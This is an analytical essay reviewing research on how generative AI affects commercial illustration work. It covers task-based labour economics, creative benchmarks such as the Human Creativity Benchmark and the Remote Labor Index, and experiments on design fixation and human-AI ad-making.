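*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) starts from the identity that workers' total pay equals the value they help to produce times labour's share of it. Automation reduces that share because machines take over tasks that people used to do, but it can also raise the value because production gets cheaper. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share equals the share of tasks that people do. If ideation is 20% of the work and software takes it over entirely, artists' share of the value falls to 80%, and their total pay holds up only if the value of the work clients buy rises by a quarter. If software took over the mockup instead, that value would have to rise to two and a half times its original level.

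Cheaper early work could raise employment and pay if clients respond strongly to lower prices. A brewery that could not afford an illustrator might now commission one, and a brand that used to pay for one campaign might pay for three. Each extra project needs finishing, so people who are good at finishing would get more work and could charge more for it. According to aleximas, employment tends to grow when a 1% fall in price raises purchases by more than 1%, and shrinks when purchases rise by less. A brewery with three beers needs only three labels however cheap they become, so growth has to come from new clients and new uses.

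Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that the worst technologies for workers are only slightly better than the people they replace, especially where those people were low-paid. When a client replaces a modestly paid illustrator with a generated picture, the illustrator loses the whole fee, and the client saves too little to pay for much other work. New tasks that hardly existed five years ago can make up for this, such as rebuilding a flat picture as a layered file or keeping a product the same across 40 generated images.

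Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks it removes. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and stock clerks. The accounting clerks lost mostly the easier tasks, and the problem-solving that remained took more training. Their average real wage rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. The stock clerks lost the harder tasks and kept the counting and shelving. Their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, though they accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand for their work ran out.

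The value claim covers both work and pay, but it can hold for both only if demand for pictures grows. If coming up with ideas is the easy part of an illustrator's job, taking it away should raise pay and reduce the number of people who can do what is left. If it is the hard part, more people can do the remaining work, and pay should fall. Which part is hard also depends on the occupation. Collecting pictures for a moodboard is a minor chore for an art director but may take up most of a junior assistant's day.

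Much depends on whether clients can split the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that when one task is easy to separate from the others, AI takes it over and the job shrinks. When it isn't, the same AI helps the person who does the whole job, and that person keeps a share of the proceeds. Princeton notes on this research list three reasons why tasks stay together: people have to coordinate, knowledge from one task helps with another, or nobody can measure the results separately.

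Some features of commercial art favour keeping the job whole, and others make it easier to split. Illustrators learn things from sketching that improve the final drawing. But clients already approve sketches as a separate step, and standard file formats let one person take over from another. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that splitting a job forces whoever receives the next part to reconstruct what came before. Illustrators who get a generated picture and a request for "something like this" have to do that reconstruction, and they may not be able to charge for it.

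Gans also argues that a job's wage reflects its most expert task, so splitting off that task can reduce income by more than it reduces hours. Suppose the heron illustrator earns $50 an hour for the whole job because clients want the ideas, but finishing alone pays $35. If a brewery does its own ideation, it buys 32 hours at $35, or $1,120. The illustrator loses 20% of the hours and 44% of the income. The remaining job is also narrower, and aleximas argues that firms have most reason to automate jobs with few tasks left, because automating the last task eliminates the whole wage. One reader of the essay concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable, then suddenly lose that value.

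Pay can also fall if clients settle for lower quality. A shop that needs a picture for a web page by tomorrow may accept a generated one with a slightly odd wing. An artist could do the job better and still lose it. This can happen even if the capability claim is true by a professional's standards, because the price depends on the client's standards.

Averages across an occupation will hide much of AI's effect on individual workers. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) estimated workers' skills at different tasks to project how generative AI would affect wages. In these projections, moderate exposure helped workers on average and high exposure harmed them, with wide differences inside each occupation. An illustrator who draws superbly but struggles for ideas would gain from AI that supplies ideas, while a colleague with the opposite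 strengths would lose.

### Data that would tell the cases apart

Autor and Thompson compare wages with employment because the two usually move in the same direction when clients want more or less work, but in opposite directions when the number of people who can do it changes. The same reasoning applies to fees and the number of commissions.

| Fee for comparable work | Number of commissions | Likely explanation |
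|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Cheap ideas bring more projects to finish |
| Falls | Rises | More people can do what remains, and clients buy more at the lower price |
| Rises | Falls | Fewer people can do what remains |
| Falls | About the same | Clients do the ideation themselves and buy only finishing |
| Falls | Falls | Clients accept cheaper finishing or do without an artist |

Several of these could happen at once in different parts of the trade, and a slump in advertising would produce the last row even without AI. The fees also have to be for comparable work. If the cheapest jobs go to software and the expensive ones stay with people, the average fee rises even though no artist has had a raise. Tracking the same artists' fees for the same kinds of job over time would avoid this.

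Researchers have tracked commissions on freelance platforms, but a count of jobs does not show whether a commission still includes ideation. Invoices that list the stages separately would show this, and so would briefs, since an editor could count how many arrive with a generated picture attached. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks for records of the time people spend on each task before and after they adopt AI, measures of the quality of the remaining tasks, and job advertisements for new specialist roles. Good evidence for the focus mechanism would be that artists spend more hours finishing each piece and get better ratings from people who do not know how the piece was made.

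Payroll data will miss much of this, partly because many illustrators are freelancers and never appear in it. Two jobs with the same wage bill can also differ in the hours people really work and how they spend them, because people put unpaid time into tasks they enjoy (Gans, *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, 2026). An illustrator who likes sketching may keep doing it in the evenings after the client has stopped paying for it, and the records would then overstate the time the tool had saved. The payroll company ADP's research arm and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab are building a measure of which tasks are gaining and losing value (ADP Research, *AI and the great job unbundling*, 2026).

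## Tests of AI output at each stage of a job

If generative tools are good for ideas and poor at finished work, professionals should rate their output lower as a job moves from ideation to refinement. Hopkins and colleagues came close to testing this in their Human Creativity Benchmark, published in June 2026. In it, 28 professional creatives from 13 countries judged AI models' output at each of the three stages.

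The test covered advertising images, brand images, product videos, desktop apps and landing pages (the web pages people reach by clicking an ad). Four models competed in each domain. The image models were OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, Seedream 4.5 and Flux 2. For the apps and landing pages, language models such as Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code. Hopkins and colleagues adapted the 93 prompts from ones professionals had supplied. Ideation prompts were for proposing a new direction, mockup prompts for developing one, and refinement prompts for making specific changes to a mockup.

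For each prompt, an evaluator compared the four results in all six possible pairs and picked the better of each pair without knowing which model had made which. The evaluator also explained the choices and rated every result from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence (how faithfully it follows the request), usability (how well it would work for the prompt and the campaign) and visual appeal (how interesting, cohesive and polished it looks).

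Usability bears most directly on the capability claim. Averaging the four models' scores gives these figures:

| Domain | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images | 2.98 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Landing pages | 3.68 | 3.92 | 4.04 |
| Desktop apps | 3.21 | 3.65 | 3.75 |
| Ad video | 3.35 | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| Brand images | 3.58 | 3.16 | 3.46 |

Under the capability claim, usability should fall in every row. It rose in three domains, and in the other two it dropped at the mockup stage and then partly recovered. The rise for apps and landing pages makes sense because a language model can change one button by rewriting a few lines of code. The rise for ad images is more surprising, because an image model redraws the picture to make an edit. Professionals also gave the models' first ideas for ads the lowest starting score, just under the midpoint of the scale. That counts against the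 half of the capability claim that almost everyone accepts.

An artist can choose a different model for each stage, so the best score may matter more than the average. From ideation to refinement, the best usability score rose from 3.03 to 4.23 for ad images and from 3.66 to 3.86 for desktop apps. It was almost unchanged for brand images (4.07 and 4.06) and fell slightly for landing pages, from 4.23 to 4.13. Only video had a large drop, from 3.81 to 3.39.

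### How far to trust the scores

These results don't prove that image models are better at finishing work than at generating ideas, because the prompts were different. Ideation prompts left the direction open, while refinement prompts asked for specific changes and sometimes included the image to be changed. If someone gives a model a good heron label and asks for larger lettering, most of what evaluators rate was already good. A specific request is also easier to satisfy. For ad images, average prompt adherence rose from 3.21 at ideation to 3.95 at refinement, while visual appeal rose only from 3.16 to 3.28.

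The samples are also small, with about 30 ratings behind each model's score at each stage. If individual ratings typically differ from their average by about a point, chance alone could produce the falls of 0.12 for brand images and 0.15 for video, but it is much less likely to have produced the rise of 0.81 for ad images.

The evaluators compared the models only with one another, not with human work, so a 4 for usability does not mean a client would have paid for the piece. All five authors list an affiliation with Contra, a network of freelance creatives that also supplied the evaluators. Contra stands to gain if professional judgement is valued, though the team has released its prompts, outputs and ratings for others to check. Some of the models are also out of date. OpenAI alone has released two image models since GPT Image 1.5.

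The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the tools are good at finishing, but better evidence that their performance doesn't generally collapse at the end of a job, though many versions of the capability claim imply that it does.

### What went wrong at refinement

The clearest failure was in video. Google's Veo 3.1 won 61% of its pairings at ideation, the highest share of any video model, but 39% at refinement, the lowest. Evaluators complained that it added new elements when the prompt asked for a targeted edit. Hopkins and colleagues also subtracted the number of unfavourable comments from the number of favourable ones on each theme. On realism, Veo fell from +6 at ideation to −3 at refinement, while Grok Imagine rose from −15 to +20. All four video models received more unfavourable than favourable comments on scene coherence, which is whether a scene holds together as the clip plays.

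In advertising, Gemini 3 Pro Image's win rate also fell, from 63% of its pairings at mockup to 39% at refinement, where evaluators criticized its typography and how accurately it showed the product. Typography made up 3% of the evaluators' comments on ad images at ideation and about 34% at refinement. For desktop apps, the late-stage complaints were about icons, accessibility and how people interact with the controls.

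Evaluators also agreed more about ad images at later stages of the job. Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For ad images, W rose from 0.345 at ideation to 0.436 at mockup and 0.549 at refinement. With five judges, that means the average correlation between two judges' rankings rose from about 0.18 to about 0.44. Professionals have different tastes in ideas but mostly notice the same flaws in execution, such as a crooked headline. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that model developers should train for the qualities on which professionals agree and leave the rest adjustable. If developers do so, the faults seen at refinement are the most likely to disappear.

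For landing pages, by contrast, agreement among evaluators fell from 0.484 at ideation to 0.333 at refinement, because by then every model was producing pages that worked and evaluators were choosing by taste.

Hopkins and colleagues report that no model led all three stages in any domain, which is broadly right but slightly too strong. In video, Veo led at ideation, Kling 3.0 at mockup and Grok Imagine at refinement. But in ad images, GPT Image 1.5 won the most pairings at ideation and mockup and tied with Seedream 4.5 at refinement. In one of the paper's tables, Gemini 3 Pro Image leads in brand images at all three stages, apparently because the table is based on how often each model came first overall, while the charts are based on pairings won. In video, apps and landing pages, the differences between the models' ratings at mockup and refinement could be due to chance, so some of the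 changes of leader may not reflect real differences. Still, someone who tries one model at one stage and generalises to "AI" could easily be wrong about the other stages.

### Whole freelance jobs

A rating of one picture does not show whether anyone would pay for the finished job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on entire projects that human professionals had already completed. The agents could run programs and use other tools, such as image and video generators.

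The researchers hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, bought samples of their past work, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects in total. Each project includes a brief, the files the professional started from, the finished work, and the time and money it took. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects fall into 23 categories, including graphic design, video and animation, 3D modelling, architecture, game development and audio.

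Three trained evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. If the professional's version had minor flaws, evaluators excused similar ones in the agent's. The majority verdict counted, and the automation rate is the share of projects that passed. Evaluators gave the same verdict 94.4% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

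In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. That is six projects, for which the original freelancers had earned $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations. They found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had several faults. Typical faults included an 8-second video when the brief asked for 8 minutes, childlike drawings built from basic shapes, and a house whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next.

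The few successes were mostly creative jobs, especially in audio and images, and included ads and logos. So even in 2025, when agents failed at almost everything, they produced some finished commercial art that evaluators thought a client would accept. Scale AI, the data company that built the index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, concluded that agents create well from a simple prompt but fail at complex editing and at briefs with many precise steps. In one jewellery project, the brief asked for a different diamond cut in an existing picture of a ring. The agent ignored the picture and delivered two new ones, which did not match each other.

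On this account, the tools are weak at changing something that already exists. This differs from the capability claim, since a logo made from scratch can be a finished product. But most commercial jobs involve an existing product, an existing brand or a sketch the client has already approved, so the practical result is often the same.

### The scores in 2026

The best score has since risen more than sixfold, to roughly one project in six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the summer of 2026, with 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Progress before that was slow. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists 3.75% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.17% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2,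 so July's best score probably understates what the models on sale in December can do.

Part of the rise comes from better working conditions for the agents. In 2025 an agent's attempt at a project cost $2.34 on average. In 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 (or $150 for Fable 5), and a computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Inkscape for vector drawing. A second agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first revised its work until the second approved it or the money ran out. The Center found that this refinement stage improved the results. The cost is no longer trivial, since Fable 5's spending limit is three-quarters of the median freelancer's fee, though only a quarter of the average one.

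The Center published three of the projects as examples and says that none of Fable 5's versions would pass as finished work. Fable 5's 3D model of a ring with a new stone was far better than earlier ones, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. Its 60-second animated ad for a tree-care company moved more smoothly and kept better time with the voiceover than older agents' versions did. The third project was a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The picture made the job look nearly done, even though a set builder could not have worked from the model.

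The Center tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which made the same mistake. The Center tuned the judge until it matched people's verdicts on older agents, but it was far too generous with newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.33%. The Center attributes this to the judge's poor command of professional software, since catching the bathroom fake requires opening the 3D file. Impressive pictures may mislead a hurried client in the same way, so judging AI work by its images alone will tend to overrate it.

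Agents' success rate on the index also stays flat or rises slightly as projects take professionals longer, which is evidence against the idea that AI fails at commercial art because the work is sustained. The Center notes that current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but cannot do some things that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or test-playing a game in real time.

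The headline rate combines design with trades such as data analysis, so it is not a figure for commercial art alone. The projects were also better defined than real ones. The freelancers who had done the work supplied the briefs, which therefore contained everything needed, and Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require dealing with a client or working in a team. Real briefs are often vague. For *Brief2Design*, Kikuchi and Ogawa (2026) interviewed six designers with 10 to 28 years' experience, all at the Japanese company CyberAgent. Some requests gave only the general context and target audience, and the designers filled the gaps by questioning the client, looking at similar past projects and using their own judgement. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that high scores on the index would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's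 work, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained.

In another way the test is harsher than practice, because the researchers told the agents not to ask questions and no client approved a sketch halfway through. An agent that misreads the brief fails the whole project, while a freelancer usually learns of the mistake when the client reviews the sketch. An illustrator using the same software would also catch many of these errors early. The index therefore measures how often AI can replace the freelancer, and is little help in judging how much of the job the software could do with an illustrator in charge.

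### The technical gaps in late 2026

In *Is AI Killing Illustration?*, Cedric Hohnstadt, an illustrator with thirty years' experience and clients such as Disney and Coca-Cola, lists what keeps generated pictures from being usable. Within a single year, four clients brought him pictures they had tried to make with AI and asked for a better version. Such repair work has become a small trade. Some of the problems he lists concern judgement, such as originality and knowing why a brand wants a squirrel as its mascot. The rest are technical, and several of those have become less severe.

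In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues taught their evaluators to look for common AI faults, including unreadable text. A year later, Kikuchi and Ogawa described legible text as something recent image models can produce. Evaluators in the Human Creativity Benchmark still marked work down for illegible lettering, so the fault has become less common but has not disappeared. Image generators also draw letters instead of using a font file, so they can imitate a brand's typeface but cannot guarantee an exact match. This gap matters least because it is easy to work around. The illustrator can ask for a heron with empty space above it and add the beer's name in the right font afterwards.

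**Small edits.** Hohnstadt's example of a small edit is rotating a flower basket by 45 degrees, which many generators could not do. The high refinement scores for ad images suggest that still-image models could often make targeted changes even before Ideogram and OpenAI released their latest editing tools. Video models often failed to make such changes.

The remaining problem is reliability, which affects agents far more than artists. If an edit leaves the rest of the picture intact nine times out of ten, an agent that makes ten edits in a row without checking will get all of them right only about 35% of the time. An artist who checks each edit and repeats the bad ones will need about 11 attempts, which is a minor nuisance. Whether someone checks each edit may explain much of the disagreement about how well AI can revise images.

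**The same character in every image.** Hohnstadt describes people making children's books whose hero looks like a different person by page 13. The evidence that developers have since solved this problem comes mainly from the companies that sell the tools. The Human Creativity Benchmark does not settle the question for still images, because its evaluators rated results individually, not as a series. In video, all four models were weak at scene coherence. An illustrator can probably get three matching herons by checking the beak and markings on each, but keeping characters consistent through a hundred-page comic is much harder.

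Another way to keep an object the same across pictures is to build it in 3D and render it from different angles, so that every picture shows the same model. Agents have had limited success with this. Fable 5's ring was a real 3D model with clumsy details, and GPT-5.5's bathroom picture did not use the 3D model at all.

**Layered files.** Hohnstadt says that AI images come without editable layers, but software can now produce them. Besides Ye and colleagues' agent, Kikuchi and Ogawa describe research systems that plan a layout and then generate the background, objects and lettering one by one. Software that splits a finished picture into layers, as inclusionAI's model does, has to invent what is behind the heron, so if the illustrator moves the bird, the newly exposed reeds are a guess. Agents can also now operate layout programs themselves. The gap is closing quickly, and for a simple ad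 or poster, choosing the right tool may already be enough to get editable layers.

For illustration, the widest gap seems to be in producing vector files. Mazeika and colleagues warned their evaluators that agents often delivered pixel images when the brief explicitly required vector art. An image generator can draw a convincing heron, but it draws in pixels. A language model can write the heron directly as vector code, but it draws much less well, and the childlike shapes that evaluators saw in 2025 probably came from this method. Automatic tracing can turn pixels into vector shapes and works tolerably on flat colour, but on a detailed drawing it leaves a tangle of points for someone to clean up.

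The Center for AI Safety reports that vector animation has improved noticeably with the newest models, which can easily handle a logo with a few clean curves. For a drawing like Giulio Villa's, in which every line varies deliberately, neither method yet produces a file that an illustrator would be glad to deliver.

**Files for the press.** Hohnstadt adds that AI makes mistakes with die lines and spot colours (premixed inks such as Pantone's). Neither benchmark reports results for print-ready packaging, and the Remote Labor Index left out deliverables in proprietary formats that its web viewer could not show. Most steps in preparing these files, such as adding a bleed or converting colours to CMYK, follow written rules and require no taste. Design programs have long automated much of this work, so an agent that can operate them should be able to learn it. A mistake is expensive, however, because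 people may not notice it until the printer has produced ten thousand labels. A brewery therefore has good reason to want a person to check the file and be answerable for it, even if the software is nearly always right.

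## Experiments on people who design with and without AI

Benchmarks that test AI on its own don't measure how it affects the work of the person using it. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who have the tool with people who don't.

Comparing illustrators who use AI with illustrators who avoid it would mislead, because the users might have been younger, busier or faster to begin with. A randomised experiment assigns the tool by chance. With enough people, the groups will be about equal in skill and enthusiasm, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the tool. This applies only to what the researchers randomised. If they randomly give some participants an AI partner and a few of them hand it most of the work, the experiment shows the effect of having the partner. The effect of handing over the work is less certain, because those people chose to do it.

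Most experiments on designing with AI last about an hour and use students or people recruited online. Participants have no client who changes the brief, and they can't set an idea aside for a week. Someone new to image generators may also use them differently from an illustrator who has used them for two years. These experiments can show that an effect exists, but they are a poor guide to how large it would be in a studio.

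### Time saved on a design someone else has chosen

The best recent evidence on whether AI saves time comes from a trial published in September 2026. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues tested Figma Make, which turns a written conversation into working screens for an app or website. All four authors work at Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

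The participants were 50 product designers, who design apps and websites, and 50 product managers, who decide what a product should do and usually leave the design to others. Half of each group, chosen at random, had access to Make, while the rest edited by hand. Everyone began with the same social media screen and did three tasks in the same order. They converted the screen to dark mode, added a "Help and Support" item to a settings menu, and built a comment panel that opens when the user clicks an icon. Each participant received a picture of the finished result, and a moderator stopped the clock once their version matched it.

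| Task | Product designers with Make | Product managers with Make |
|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | 1 min 21 s slower (could be chance) | 3 min 13 s faster (could be chance) |
| Settings menu | 1 min 10 s faster (could be chance) | 4 min 34 s faster |
| Comment panel | 7 min 41 s faster | 15 min faster |
| All three | 7 min 30 s faster | 22 min 46 s faster |

With the three tasks weighted equally, people with Make finished about 20% sooner. The designers' total saving of 17% was barely statistically significant, and a second analysis estimated it at about 3 minutes, which could easily be due to chance. Designers clearly saved time only on the comment panel, the longest and hardest task.

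These times cover only people who finished, and Make raised the share of managers who completed the comment panel by 38 percentage points. Managers who could finish only with Make's help were probably slower than the rest, so the table may understate how much time Make saved.

The only check on the quality of the designs was whether they matched the picture. Among participants with Make, 20% said they had done much better work than they could have done in Figma outside the study, compared with 2% of those without it. Participants with Make also rated the tasks 0.8 points easier on a seven-point scale. Both differences came from the managers. The designers reported no clear change in ease or quality.

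The target picture set the direction, so no one had to think of an idea. All the time saved was in execution, where AI is supposed to help least, and most of the benefit went to non-designers. Without Make, the managers took about 26 minutes longer than the designers, and Make cut the managers' time by about 22 minutes. At the brewery, the equivalent would be the owner changing a label's layout without calling the illustrator. But app screens are built from standard parts, so the result is a better guide to layout than to illustration, such as drawing a heron.

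### How researchers measure fixation

To test whether a tool changes people's ideas, researchers use a method from Jansson and Smith's work on design fixation, because an experiment that gives participants the answer cannot show this. Jansson and Smith gave two groups the same design problem and showed one group an example solution. The groups produced about the same number of designs, but the group that saw the example included more of its features.

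Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, applied the method to image generators. In May 2023 they gave 60 people, including students of design, business and computing, 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot character that had to seem kind, loving, caring and intelligent. Everyone saw an example, a friendly robot with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people then worked unaided, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4, the current version at the time.

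Two raters who did not know which sketch came from which group counted the robot's features in each one and sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types. The scores work as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design fixation | features copied from the example ÷ 14 | 7 features copied: 0.50 |
| Fluency | number of sketches a person drew | 5 sketches: 5 |
| Variety | (types that person drew − 1) ÷ (83 − 1) | 5 types: 0.05 |
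| Originality | 1 − share of the other 59 people who drew the same type | 6 others drew it: 0.90 |

The study's statistical estimates imply that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the robot's 14 features when the person worked unaided, 4.6 with Google Images and 4.9 with Midjourney. Ordinary picture search, which illustrators have used for decades, increased fixation nearly as much as AI images did. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from looking at pictures while trying to think of something new.

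Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also report that people with Midjourney produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality, but the evidence for this is weaker. They estimate a 76% probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches, and image search reduced it more. After adjusting for the time each person spent drawing, they found that Midjourney users were no less productive, which suggests that these users made fewer sketches mainly because they spent time at the screen. They estimate an 86% probability that Midjourney reduced variety. Originality fell by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call negligible.

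The prompts help explain the fixation. Participants wrote 117 of them, averaging three or four words each. Of these, 44% included at least one word from the brief, and 57% mentioned a robot or chatbot. Midjourney returned humanoid robots in 206 of its 468 images. The more features an image shared with the example, the more the next sketch tended to share too (a correlation of 0.56). One participant said he would "just kind of copy it and then tweak it". The correlation doesn't prove that the images caused the copying, because a person who already had robots in mind would both ask for them and draw them.

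Another participant typed "goddess" and moved away from the robot, but then drew three versions of a woman's face that closely resembled Midjourney's. The researchers call this fixation displacement. Their score misses it because it counts only features of the original robot, so it rates these sketches as fairly free of fixation. The score also overstates fixation, since the robot had eyes, a mouth and ears, and any drawing of a face will have some of those. A commercial artist who asks a generator for ideas runs the same risk of sticking to the generated picture.

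Not everyone got stuck on the example. One participant began with unrelated prompts such as "dragon", moved on to a robot based on Einstein, dropped it, and finished with an abstract design that looked nothing like the example.

### Contrary results and possible remedies

In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Fu, Bin and colleagues (2024) asked 36 designers, nearly all under 30, to make social media ads for a real organisation. Each designer worked once with ChatGPT and its image generator and once without, in random order. Five experts from the organisation then rated 105 ads without knowing which ones were made with AI. They found the AI ads more creative and more "weird", but no better in usefulness, visual appeal or fit with the brand. They also complained more often that the AI ads were too busy.

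This is consistent with the fixation result because the two experiments measured different things. The client's experts judged whether one ad looked unusual to them. Wadinambiarachchi's raters assessed how much a sketch borrowed from an example and how many other people had drawn something similar. An ad can surprise a client who has seen few AI pictures while resembling what the same software gives everyone else. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) extends the term fixation to the software itself, since it can also keep returning to the same ideas.

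Later studies have mostly tried to fix the problem by changing how people use the software. One approach is to have people draw before they see any generated images. In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) built a generator that turns a sketch into a deliberately rough coloured-pencil drawing, because they thought a polished picture would be hard to rethink. Nine design students invented mascots using this version, one that took typed prompts, and one that took a sketch with a few word tags. They tended to produce more ideas when they sketched, but the results for variety, originality and quality were inconclusive, as expected with so few participants. The students preferred typing. If working artists do too, they may not choose a sketch-based tool even if it helps.

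*Inkspire* (2025) also combines sketching with less detailed AI images. In a 12-person comparison, participants found it more inspiring and satisfying than a standard tool that generates images from sketches. This is evidence of how the tool felt to use, but little evidence of whether the ideas were better.

Other remedies change how people and the AI converse. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) tested a system with separate modes for exploring and refining ideas. People looked at more distinct ideas with it than with ChatGPT, and sent about half as many prompts to rework each group of similar images. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with an AI that asked them questions had more diverse ideas than people who received a complete answer at once. The AI's suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in one task but not in another, where people were inventing products.

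People can also start without the AI. *Timing Matters* (2025) gave 60 people a writing task. Half used a language model from the start, and half thought alone first. Those who began with the model scored 0.90 on a measure of overlap with the model's ideas, and the others scored 0.65, so a person who thinks first keeps more of their own ideas. Those who thought alone first also wrote more ideas, 5.6 on average against 3.9, though that gap could be chance. The two groups' ideas were about equally diverse.

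Experiments that last a single sitting may also exaggerate the problem. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports two randomised trials in which people wrote with AI over a longer exchange. They gradually moved away from the first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity. An illustrator with three days for sketches has more time to move away from a generated picture than a student with 20 minutes. No large study has yet tested any of these remedies with professional illustrators making pictures.

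### Real advertisements with a human or an AI partner

The largest experiment on making ads is Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). In October 2024 they recruited people online, paired each one at random with another person or with an AI agent, and gave them 40 minutes to make as many good ads as they could for a think tank's annual report. The analysis covers 2,234 people and 11,024 ads. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could chat, write and edit the copy, and choose or generate pictures, but only a human could submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of partner they had, but about 95% of those with an AI worked it out.

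People treated the AI agent as someone to give orders to. They sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner, and more of those messages were about the task. They also made 73% fewer edits to the copy themselves. The AI did 58% of the writing, compared with an average of 50% for a human partner.

People with an AI partner each produced 50% more ads than people with a human partner. A human pair made more ads in total than one person with an AI, but with twice the labour. A separate panel of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. The text of the human-AI ads scored about 0.3 points higher and the pictures about 0.1 points lower. Ju and Aral suggest the AI was poor at judging which picture would attract attention, while two people could argue about it until they found one they both liked. Both kinds of team could generate pictures with DALL-E 3 or use stock photos, so the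 result doesn't show whether AI pictures are worse than human ones.

The human-AI teams' copy was also more alike. The researchers assessed this by converting each ad's wording into numbers that represent its meaning and measuring how far it was from its group's average. They did not measure whether the pictures were alike. People who left more of the writing to the AI produced better and more uniform text, but they chose how much to delegate, so differences between the people may partly explain the pattern.

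In early 2025 the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on X, where they appeared 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks. The two kinds of ad did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and time spent reading the report. Each extra point for text quality went with a click-through rate about 3.5% higher, so the AI teams' better text would have raised their rate by roughly 1%, which is hard to detect among everything else that affects clicks.

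When an AI took a colleague's place in the experiment, people directed more and wrote less, and their copy became more alike. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it cannot show how much the agent added to one person's work. The agent used GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, which are old by now, and newer agents may choose pictures better.

### AI that writes the draft and AI that comments on it

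Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, compared two roles for AI in writing advertising copy, whereas Ju and Aral's agent could do anything at any time. Some of the participants, who included experts and nonexperts, used a language model as a ghostwriter, which did most of the writing. Others used it as a sounding board, which gave feedback on what they had written, and others worked without it. The researchers then ran the ads on major social media platforms and counted clicks.

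The sounding board improved the nonexperts' ads, and their copy became closer in meaning to the experts'. The ghostwriter gave no significant benefit, and it made the experts' ads worse. Chen and Chan concluded from the texts that people who received a draft anchored on it, staying close to it instead of writing what they otherwise would have.

This is similar to design fixation, but with an outcome that clients care about. It also suggests that skill doesn't protect against the effect. An expert copywriter has more to lose by accepting someone else's starting point, because the expert's own would probably have been better. A comparable case for illustrators is a client who sends a generated picture with the brief. The picture may help an illustrator whose own first drafts are weak, but it may make a strong illustrator's work worse.

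The analogy is imperfect. Editing a sentence is easy, but redrawing a composition takes hours, so an illustrator might be even more reluctant to abandon a generated start. But the models have improved since the experiment, and sticking to a better draft does less harm.

### Why the moment of entry matters

Using AI as a ghostwriter differs from using it as a sounding board in both what the AI does (writing or commenting) and when it does it (before or after the person's draft). Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, tested timing more directly. They put 444 students at a Chinese university into 148 teams of three and asked each team to combine two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map, into a new product. The teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to choose and develop the best, and 10 for a final check. The researchers randomly assigned teams to have a language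 model during the search, during the selection, throughout or never. A fifth group had it during the search with a warning not to rely on it.

Four industry professionals scored the written proposals for creativity, using a composite mostly made up of seven-point ratings. Teams that had AI during the search averaged 4.88, teams that had it during the selection averaged 4.52, and teams without it averaged 4.39. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Teams that had AI throughout did no better than teams that had it only at the start.

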